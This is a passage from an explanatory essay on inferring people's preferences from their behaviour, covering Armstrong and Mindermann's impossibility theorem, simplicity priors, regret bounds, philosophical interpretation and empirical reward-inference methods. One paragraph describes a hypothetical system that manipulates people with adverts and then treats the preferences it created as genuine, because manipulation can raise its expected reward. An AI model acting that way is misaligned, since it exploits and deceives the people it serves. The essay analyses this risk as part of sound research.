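Here the planning model is a function, called a *planner*, that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. A *planner-reward pair*, written (p, R), is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. To keep the mathematics simple, each policy assigns exactly one action to each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

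Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. For instance, Bob may hate smoking more than anything and still smoke, if his planner would make him smoke whatever he preferred. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, and can rule out only planners that don't produce the observed policy for any reward function.

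Observing Bob in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the planning model is known, but it doesn't help when the model is unknown. The observer can treat all the environments as parts of one large environment, and the theorem applies to Bob's policy there too.

For a Bayesian observer, the difficulty appears in the likelihood. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners:

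P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum cannot be calculated without a prior over planners, P(p). Suppose a woman always goes to the café. The probability of that policy, given that she prefers the café, is 1 if everyone pursues what they prefer, but 0.8 if one person in five does the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the likelihood undefined. Most of the methods described so far avoid the problem by giving one planner a probability of 1. Evans and colleagues instead spread the probability over a short, preselected list of planners.

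Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further assumption. Here the behaviour is what is, and the reward function describes what ought to happen from the person's point of view.

### A maximiser and a minimiser

The agent that chose A, then A, then B might be a noisy maximiser, with β = 2, or a noisy minimiser, with β = −2, which tends to choose the option it likes less. As before, the preferred option is worth 1 and the other 0.

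| Agent | Probability of choosing A | Likelihood of A, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, prefers A | 0.881 | 0.0925 |
| Minimiser, prefers B | 0.881 | 0.0925 |
| Maximiser, prefers B | 0.119 | 0.0125 |
| Minimiser, prefers A | 0.119 | 0.0125 |

A maximiser who prefers A and a minimiser who prefers B are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, so the posterior odds between them always equal the prior odds. The observer can learn from more data only whether the agent belongs to the upper or lower half of the table.

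This puts a ceiling on what he can conclude about the agent's preferences. Suppose he starts with no idea which option the agent prefers:

| Prior probability that the agent is a maximiser | Probability that it prefers A, after A, A, B | After 300 choices in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The idea that someone acts against some of their preferences is harder to dismiss than the idea that they minimise everything they care about. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. An observer may infer that she would rather not, and that the habit is a mistake. Another observer may infer that people want heroin and that avoiding it is a mistake, since anyone who tried it would go on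 to act as if they wanted it. Both inferences can fit all the behaviour, given a suitable model of error.

The post compares the problem with physics. No observation could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. The choice between these theories has no practical importance, because both make the same predictions. But the choice between two reward functions that predict the same behaviour does matter, because a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

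For example, a system might show people manipulative adverts, observe that they buy the product, and infer that they love it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this behaviour fits both a rational planner with a reward function that favours the product once the person has seen the advert, and the person's original reward function with a planner that stops working properly after the advert. Even if the system gives the second explanation a very high probability, manipulating people may still increase the expected reward. If the preference it creates is very easy to satisfy, a small probability that the preference is genuine can be enough.

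### Half the worst possible loss

How badly could someone go wrong by acting on the wrong reward function? The *regret* of a policy π is the difference between the best expected return that any policy could achieve and the return that π achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V\*(R) is the best possible expected return under R, and V(π, R) is the return from following π. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy π an assistant follows,

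max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over all policies and all R of the regret)

Suppose an assistant has to bring a woman either A or B, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The worst mistake is to bring an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. The assistant risks that regret if it always brings A, but if it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1. This is half the maximum, and by the theorem no policy can do better.

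The general result follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the worst possible regret, and suppose that a terrible policy has this regret under R, so the best policy for R beats it by M. For any other policy π, the gap between the best policy and π and the gap between π and the terrible policy add up to M, so one of them must be at least M/2. If the first gap is at least M/2, π has a regret of at least M/2 under R. Otherwise, π beats the terrible policy by at least M/2 under R. The terrible policy then beats π by the same amount under −R, so π has a regret of at least M/2 under −R.

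Everitt and colleagues considered a machine whose reward signal is corrupted in an unknown way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to an observer who sees behaviour corrupted by unknown biases. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer remarks that applying the theorem this way didn't take much work and advises them to concentrate on simplicity, where their main contribution lies.

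The bound describes the worst case for an observer who knows nothing about which reward functions are likely. If he is 99 per cent sure that A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the reverse, his expected regret from bringing A is only 0.02. A good prior would therefore solve the problem in practice, and one that favours simple explanations is an obvious candidate.

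### Three very simple explanations of Bob

A general preference for simplicity often makes inference possible despite this kind of impossibility result. Without it, a thousand sunrises would be no evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, because for every rule that predicts another sunrise, there is one that fits the past equally well and predicts darkness. Rules with a sudden exception usually take longer to describe, so a preference for simplicity gives them less weight.

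Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of complexity.

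They then construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy and call them *degenerate*. Applied to Bob, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting account of Bob | How to maximise the reward for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns Bob's policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | He wants nothing | Do anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does in each state, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does | Keep him smoking |
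| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does | Stop him doing anything he now does |

None of these helps anyone who wants to know what Bob cares about. But they are close to the simplest compatible pairs, for the following reason:

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for Bob's policy.
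2. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, only has to compare the available actions, and its reward function only has to check whether an action is the one the policy would choose.
3. So every degenerate pair satisfies this inequality, where K is complexity and c is the length of the added instructions:

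K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

A similar argument applies to the maximiser and the minimiser. The negative of a planner, −p, reverses the sign of the reward function before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged, because (−p)(−R) = p(R). The true pair and the pair with exactly the opposite preferences differ in description length by at most a few instructions, whatever the true pair is.

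### How close is close enough?

A small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. Under the simplicity prior, ten extra bits make a hypothesis about 1,000 times less probable, and 100 extra bits about 10³⁰ times less probable. If the true pair were 100 bits shorter than every alternative, the observer would be practically certain of it, even though the degenerate pairs were "close" to it in length.

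The reviewer who found the regret bound unoriginal also asked for an upper limit on the constant c, because the draft placed the degenerate pairs among a set of simplest pairs whose size grew exponentially with c. The final version has a different theorem but still gives no number. It calls a computer language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

The proofs therefore don't show that a simplicity prior would favour a degenerate pair over the true one, because that depends on how long the true pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair *reasonable* if it fits human judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong. They conjecture that no reasonable pair is close to the minimum length.

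| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| No policy can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair | Proved, if the language can express the added instructions in c bits |
| Reversing both planner and reward changes the length by at most c bits | Proved, on the same condition |
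| Reasonable pairs are not close to the minimum length | Conjecture, supported by informal arguments |

Skalse and Abate summarise the work as showing that degenerate solutions always exist when a learner tries to infer both the planner and the reward function with a bias towards joint simplicity. The proofs support that summary, but without the conjecture they don't imply that such a learner would choose a degenerate solution.

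### Is the reasonable explanation really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human biases. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would let the observer calculate how far each of Bob's choices falls short of the best one. This calculation is trivial with the degenerate pairs, because Bob either never makes a mistake or always makes the same one. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

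This argument doesn't rule out that the reasonable pair is the simplest. The degenerate pairs contain Bob's whole policy, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it. That program might itself work by applying a realistic planner to a realistic reward function. If so, the degenerate pairs would have to include the reasonable pair and add something, which would make them longer. Similarly, the shortest program for printing a long table of the planets' positions might apply the law of gravity to their masses and starting positions. The masses aren't in the table, but including them would make the program shorter.

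Armstrong and Mindermann can reply that there would then be a short recipe for inferring someone's preferences from their behaviour, and people have looked for one for thousands of years without success. They call this failure indicative but not proof. It may not even be strong evidence, because a recipe can be short and still impossible to follow. For example, "Try every program in order of length until one produces the policy" fits on one line, but nobody could finish carrying it out.

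Their better argument is that human judgements about rationality differ. A study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say about their own values. If different people find different pairs reasonable, choosing one requires knowing whose judgement to follow, and Bob's policy doesn't contain that information. Someone could still answer that some of these people are wrong about rationality.

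The NeurIPS reviewer at first thought the draft hadn't justified its assumption of extra complexity, but the authors' response convinced them. The assumption is probably right, though perhaps for a reason other than how detailed human biases are. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may resemble a simulation of a brain, with no separate parts that correspond to a planner and a reward function.

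### Would another kind of simplicity work?

The length of a program depends on the language. The conjecture is false in a language that represents the true pair by the single symbol 0 and everything else by very long strings. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and note that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. The complexities given by any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Designing a language to make the true pair short would also require already knowing the true pair.

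The choice of language matters even for the maximiser and the minimiser. If a language has a built-in instruction for finding the highest value, and reversing it takes ten extra bits, the maximiser starts out about 1,000 times more probable than the minimiser. The minimiser has the same advantage if the built-in instruction finds the lowest value instead. Either way, the observer would be confident only because of the language's design.

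Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem. The greedy planner is slow because it has to run Bob's policy once for every action it compares, but the indifferent planner runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to make the other two degenerate pairs nearly as fast, if the planner can read the reward function's program and not just its output. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help either, because in every degenerate pair one of the two is trivial.

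Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the observer could still divide the complexity however he likes by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others. They add that, in their experience, such suggestions came mostly from a wish to avoid the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards.

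*Resource-rational* models, which treat biases as the best use of limited time and computation, are a more principled alternative. If they worked well enough, the observer could calculate how a limited mind ought to plan without making a separate assumption about each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory explain many biases and provide a prior over planners. They object that it seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the ones evolution optimises for. A resource-rational model of Bob might accurately explain how his brain promotes survival and reproduction but leave out much of what he cares about.

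*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue against explaining behaviour by preferences at all. On this theory, people act by completing patterns, drawing on their memories, their identity and the social situation, and rational behaviour is one of the scripts they learn. The paper argues that this explains the same behaviour with fewer basic assumptions than theories based on preferences, which have to assume both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context. But having fewer basic assumptions doesn't necessarily mean having a shorter program, because a network trained on a lifetime of social experience would also take a great many bits to describe. If the theory is right, Bob has no fixed reward function for the observer to find, though someone who wants to help him would still have to decide whether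 to offer him a cigarette.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorems assume that the observer knows only the policy, not the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game between Alice and Bob to illustrate what the observer might gain from knowing the process. Alice has an excellent hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

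She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the cards he needs. The call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code. If she plays for money, the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she plays for love, the code estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This difference reveals her motive only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so the observer would have to decide which patterns of activity count as estimates and which as wants. Knowledge of the brain can rule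 out explanations that fit the policy, but the observer still needs assumptions to interpret the brain's activity.

In real life, an observer could also watch Alice when she already knows Bob's cards. If she calls with a winning hand and folds with a losing one, most people would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this reasoning already relies on many assumptions about how Alice turns her wants into actions.

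### What people assume about one another

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, even though the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. An observer who adopted them could infer the rest from data, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number would be enough.

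This answer is in slight tension with their evidence that judgements of rationality vary between people and cultures. The two are consistent if people share most, but not all, of their normative assumptions. Agreement also doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, since people who share a mistaken assumption will agree too.

An observer who assumes less about how an agent chooses can generally infer less about her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning what to do. If he assumes only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero, he can infer which action she prefers in each state, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. If he assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, he can estimate her whole reward function, with an error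 that depends on how often she visits each state. According to the paper, the Boltzmann assumption isn't a realistic account of limited rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action.

Philosophers had discussed a similar problem long before. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside him and how he would behave in other circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His answer relies on principles that he takes from our common-sense understanding of people, two of which directly constrain Karl's desires:

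- The *Rationalization Principle* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does.
- The *Principle of Charity* requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, as far as the interpreter can judge.

Lewis borrows a description of charity from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wanted an interpretation that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis's version is more flexible, allowing for mistakes the interpreter would have made with Karl's evidence and for tastes Karl could have acquired from his upbringing, such as a liking for raw eel.

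Together, these principles rule out the degenerate accounts of Bob. The indifferent and anti-greedy planners violate the Rationalization Principle, because Bob's desires give him no reason to act as he does. The greedy planner satisfies it, because Bob always gets what he wants. But a man whose only desire is to do whatever he does is very unlike the people interpreting him, so charity counts against that account.

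Lewis regards such principles as part of what words like "desire" mean. A state that regularly made Bob avoid its object wouldn't be a desire, so the anti-greedy pair is hardly a rival theory of his desires. This makes the principles seem less arbitrary than an ordinary prior, but the observer still has to add them to the data, as he does with normative assumptions.

They are also least helpful when an observer most needs them. Lewis accepts that sometimes no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly and several compromises are equally good. He gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. Bob's case is much the same, because the Rationalization Principle supports the view that he wants to smoke, while charity supports the view that he wants to be healthy. Lewis does not accept, however, that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone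 proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that the Rationalization Principle narrows down the possible interpretations less than Lewis hoped. Lewis and Davidson both relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which preferences generally determine only the product of a prospect's probability and its utility. A product of 4 could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 8, or 0.8 times 5. Even a complete record of a perfectly consistent woman's preferences may therefore not reveal which of two events she thinks more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that other decision theories avoid this problem only by requiring more consistency than real people have, or by using information about her mind that the interpreter doesn't yet have. Charity doesn't necessarily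 determine the right interpretation either, because three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would probably interpret her charitably in three different ways.

The reason for attributing preferences also matters. Dennett recommended treating people as rational agents because doing so helps predict what they will do. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that someone who wants to satisfy another person's preferences has a different purpose, so predicting behaviour isn't enough.

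### Why better prediction doesn't help

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without any theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical difficulty, but he considers even this version wide open.

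Christiano argues that if inferred preferences are meant to help a machine do better than a person, the machine can't just copy the person. It needs a model of the person's errors to learn what to leave out. He therefore considers the error model the main part of the problem and says it "isn't an afterthought". Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but predicting someone's decisions more accurately doesn't show how to separate the good part of them from the bad.

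Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city, running a company or choosing good policies. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people to reproduce, and describing how these decisions depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be no easier than describing human behaviour completely. He thinks enough progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but that cognitive scientists are much more likely to find that the question wasn't well defined.

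## What evidence beyond the observed behaviour can supply the planning model?

An agent that usually picks A over B could be a maximiser that prefers A or a minimiser that prefers B, and more choices between A and B won't show which. But an observer who already knows that the agent prefers A can use those choices to learn how it plans. With β = 2, a maximiser is 7.4 times as likely as a minimiser to choose A, A, B, so an observer who at first thought the two equally likely now gives the maximiser a probability of 88 per cent. If the agent next picks C over D, and the observer knows nothing else about its preference between them, he can be 79 per cent sure that it prefers C. Without the earlier task, he would have stayed at 50 per cent.

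Knowing what an agent wants in some tasks therefore avoids the impossibility theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann, but only by assuming that the agent plans the same way in those tasks as in the ones where its preferences are unknown. That assumption can be false, since a person might choose lunch sensibly and still put off writing a paper until the last day.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

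Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The six agents were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version that made random slips.

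The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration but whose details can change in training. When the observer knows some of the rewards, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Train the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards until it turns those rewards into the agent's policies.
2. Freeze the network. On each of 1,000 other grids, adjust a guess at the rewards until the network produces the policy that the agent followed there.

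When the observer knows none of the rewards, Shah and colleagues assume instead that the agent is close to optimal:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on random grids, and train the network to imitate it.
2. Use this network to make a first estimate of the real agent's rewards.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the agent's behaviour better.

The table shows how much of the maximum true reward someone would get by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and did not adjust them afterwards. The last row is for an exact planner that assumes a nearly optimal agent, used in place of the network.

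| Source of the planner | Average over 12 agents | Naive discounter | Naive discounter with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, optimality assumed | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network, Boltzmann rationality assumed | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Network, started near optimal and adjusted | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Exact planner, near-optimality assumed | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

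Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps, but that the network's inaccuracies outweigh the benefit. This holds for the agents without random slips, where the exact planner did better than both learning algorithms for all six. Assuming optimality did little harm there, probably because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals which square is best, even if it takes an odd route. But for the agents with slips, the planner learned from known rewards did better than the exact one for five of the six, often by a wide margin.

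The near-optimal starting point was essential. When Shah and colleagues left it out and trained the network and rewards together from scratch, acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet on grids with the walls rearranged, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. An observer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the agent's preferences.

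### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

An observer with enough examples of behaviour for which the reward is known may not need a planning model. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network on such examples to predict rewards from behaviour. One part of the network condenses recordings of an agent's movements into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in any state. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions.

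With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and successful training, the predictions converge on the posterior mean of the reward function. An observer needs only this mean to choose the policy with the smallest expected loss, as Ramachandran and Amir had shown. So the method amounts to Bayesian inference in which the training examples supply the prior and the planning model, and nobody has to write them down.

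The main tests used a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks. Each task came with 100 recordings of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the recordings showed it only reaching towards the goal, as a person might point. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for policies trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the recordings got no closer to the goal.

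Consistent mistakes were easy to correct. In some recordings, the arm reached for the mirror image of the goal, and the network learned to reflect the position back. Random movements did more harm because they destroyed information that training could not restore.

The method also did nearly as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' grids, where, for every type of agent, it matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards. The harmful inaccuracy they found in 2019 may therefore come from learning a planner and then inverting it, rather than from learning itself.

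The method still needs many labelled examples. In the pick-up task, with recordings that circled the wrong spot, policies closed 78 per cent of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks but 50 per cent after training on 80. With 80 tasks and only 100 labelled states in each, they closed 2 per cent. When the labelled states didn't cover places that the policy could later explore, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the policy pursued them.

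For human preferences, the harder problem is getting the labels. In a simulator, the rewards are known. An experimenter can ask someone to land a spacecraft in a game and reasonably assume that they are trying to, but nobody can label how much Bob values smoking without already knowing what the observer is trying to infer. The observer has to assume that the planning errors Bob makes with cigarettes also appear in tasks where his aims are obvious. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks, because people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

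### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A more modest approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and learn only β, using behaviour for which the reward is known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give a person a reward function to pursue, record what they do, and pick the β that makes those actions most probable. If the person knows that one route is worth 1 more than another and takes it in 14 trials out of 20, the best-fitting β is log(14/6), or about 0.85. The observer then uses that β to infer what the person wants when nobody has given them a reward function.

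They fit β separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two recorded attempts at a task, and interventions in which the person stops a robot partway. The Boltzmann formula is the same for all three, and only the options differ. In a comparison, the options are the two attempts, and each attempt's total reward replaces its Q-value. Someone may well have a high β when comparing two attempts and a low one when steering a robot with awkward controls.

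Getting β wrong is worse in one direction than in the other. If someone makes a choice that is worse than the best option by some loss, then under the true reward function:

likelihood of the choice ≤ exp(−β × loss)

When a mistaken action is worth 1 less than the best one, its likelihood is at most 0.37 if the observer assumes β = 1 and at most 0.007 if the observer assumes β = 5. One mistake can therefore almost rule out the true reward function if the assumed β is too high, whereas too low a β mostly just slows learning. Even if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is still among those that fit best. Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone who can't estimate β well to underestimate it rather than overestimate it.

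#### Which biases does it help with?

In simulations with four calibration reward functions and five pieces of feedback for each, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one for Boltzmann-rational people. Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic errors. Fitting β improved on a default of β = 1 for people who were short-sighted or who cared too much about the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help for people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about what would happen. The fitted β often did much worse than a correct model of the bias, even where fitting helped.

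Part of the explanation is that short-sighted people had about the same best-fitting β whatever they wanted, so a value learned on one reward function was still right for another. For optimists, the best-fitting β varied with the reward function, so calibration on known rewards didn't carry over. But a stable β isn't enough to infer preferences. β was also stable when the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1. The Boltzmann model then fitted their behaviour closely under almost any reward function, so the observer could predict them well without being able to tell what they wanted.

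#### When is a comparison worth more than a demonstration?

A demonstration can be more informative than a comparison because the person picks from everything they could have done, not just from two options. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations have this advantage only when people are fairly reliable. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both.

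Suppose a woman has ten routes home, and an observer knows that one of two particular routes is worth 1 to her and the other nine are worth nothing. If β is 0.5 and he asks her to demonstrate a route, she takes one of those two only 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise he learns nothing. If he asks her to compare the two instead, every answer gives him some evidence. If β is 10, she nearly always demonstrates the best route, so a demonstration tells him almost as much as a comparison. And if any of the ten might be the best, a single demonstration can identify it, while a comparison covers only two routes.

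An observer with the wrong β may therefore ask the wrong questions as well as misread the answers. An experiment tested this with seven people on a grid where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inferences from their demonstrations but made no difference to inferences from their comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly anyway. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, but the result fits the simulations.

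Calibration also assumes that the person adopts the reward function they are given. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose the procedure for simplicity, not because it would be practical everywhere. Another assumption is that all the kinds of feedback express the same preferences with different amounts of noise. If Bob says he would rather live next week as a non-smoker and then smokes all week, the observer must decide which is the noisy one. Tasks with known rewards can show that Bob is generally more careful when he compares options than when he acts, but they can't show that this is true of smoking.

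### Asking people about their own mistakes

Asking Bob whether he regrets smoking, as most people would, helps settle his case only if the observer assumes something about how people's statements relate to their preferences. Under the impossibility theorem, his answer is more behaviour, and a planner that makes him smoke regardless of his preferences could equally make him say "I wish I didn't".

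Suppose an observer sees Bob smoke and thinks it equally likely that Bob values smoking and that his smoking is a mistake. Bob then says it is a mistake. If 80 per cent of smokers who are making a mistake would say so, and only 20 per cent of those who value smoking would say the same, the probability that Bob is making a mistake rises to 0.8. If 60 per cent of those who value smoking would call it a mistake, because their families expect them to, the probability rises only to 0.57. The observer would need a group of smokers whose preferences he already knew to measure these percentages.

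Armstrong and Mindermann give more specific reasons not to simply adopt people's assessments of their own rationality. People tend to overlook their own biases, and researchers discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that nobody has a very good intuitive grasp of them. Bob's answer might also depend on what the observer asked him just before.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own example of a normative assumption uses what happens inside a person. In the poker game, an observer who trusts the labels in Alice's code can learn from them how she plans, and can then infer what she wants from her call. They present this as an illustration and don't test it. Bob's word "mistake" is a label of the same kind. Taking it at face value is probably right more often than not, but we think so because of our general knowledge of people.

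### Letting a language model fill in the details

Much of that general knowledge is in writing, so a language model trained on a great deal of text might be able to supply parts of the planning model. Evans and colleagues had to write each bias and each candidate preference by hand. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, divide the work differently:

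1. A language model proposes hypotheses about what the agent wants.
2. For each hypothesis, it reasons about the agent's situation and estimates how likely the agent is to take each available action.
3. Ordinary arithmetic applies Bayes' rule to these estimates after every action.

In the main test, an agent walks between rooms towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one that it could see from the start. With GPT-4o as the language model, the combined method gave a probability of 48.4 per cent to the hypothesis that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave that hypothesis 1.2 per cent when it answered directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, the combined method lowered the probability to 0.3 per cent.

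Language models can also supply knowledge about circumstances that a hand-written planner would leave out. In another scenario, Carol watches her colleague Alice choose lunch four times. Alice picks Thai food once, but the other three times she eats something plain because she is ill or has little choice. GPT-4o alone put 62.2 per cent of its probability on a taste for plain or comfort food and 4.7 per cent on Thai and Indian food, which Alice really liked. The combined method put 37.1 per cent on Thai and Indian food.

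The results were more mixed on a set of questions about people searching for things in a flat. The combined method, using GPT-4, got 67.5 per cent right, against 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 per cent for people. On questions where the person had a false belief about where something was, it got only 46.6 per cent right, hardly better than GPT-4 alone. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses. It may also leave some out, and a preference it never proposes has a prior of zero.

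In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a description of a situation into a program. The program specifies the possible actions, what the agent can see, and the goals, beliefs and costs the agent might have. A Bayesian engine then inverts the program.

This makes it easy to change the rules. In one maze, a player walks past some keys towards a more distant one. If each key opens one door, people infer that the player wants gem B. If a key can open several doors, the same steps are equally good evidence for gem A and gem B, and the system changes its answer as people do. On the food-truck problem that Baker and colleagues had studied, its judgements about what the agent wanted correlated at 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's o3 reasoning model answering directly. When Ying, Truong and colleagues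 kept the program but had the language model do the inference itself, the correlation fell to 0.19.

The language model writes almost everything in the program except the rule for choosing actions, which is always the Boltzmann formula. It can therefore give an agent false beliefs but not a tendency to give in to temptation. The scores also measure agreement with human observers, so a program can score well even when it and the observers share a mistaken assumption about the agent.

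Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, focus on what each person could have known. In their example, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she believed it was in the cabinet, and misleading him if she knew it was on the table. Their system keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did, and lets an event affect an inference only if the relevant character had access to it. In a test with objects that moved while a character wasn't looking, these records raised accuracy about the character's beliefs from 22 to 99 per cent. The records don't specify what a person with those beliefs would do, so someone still has to supply that part of the planning model.

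### Do language models expect people to make mistakes?

If a language model supplies the likelihoods, its assumptions about how people choose become the planning model. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They had five language models predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems, where the options were gambles such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10.

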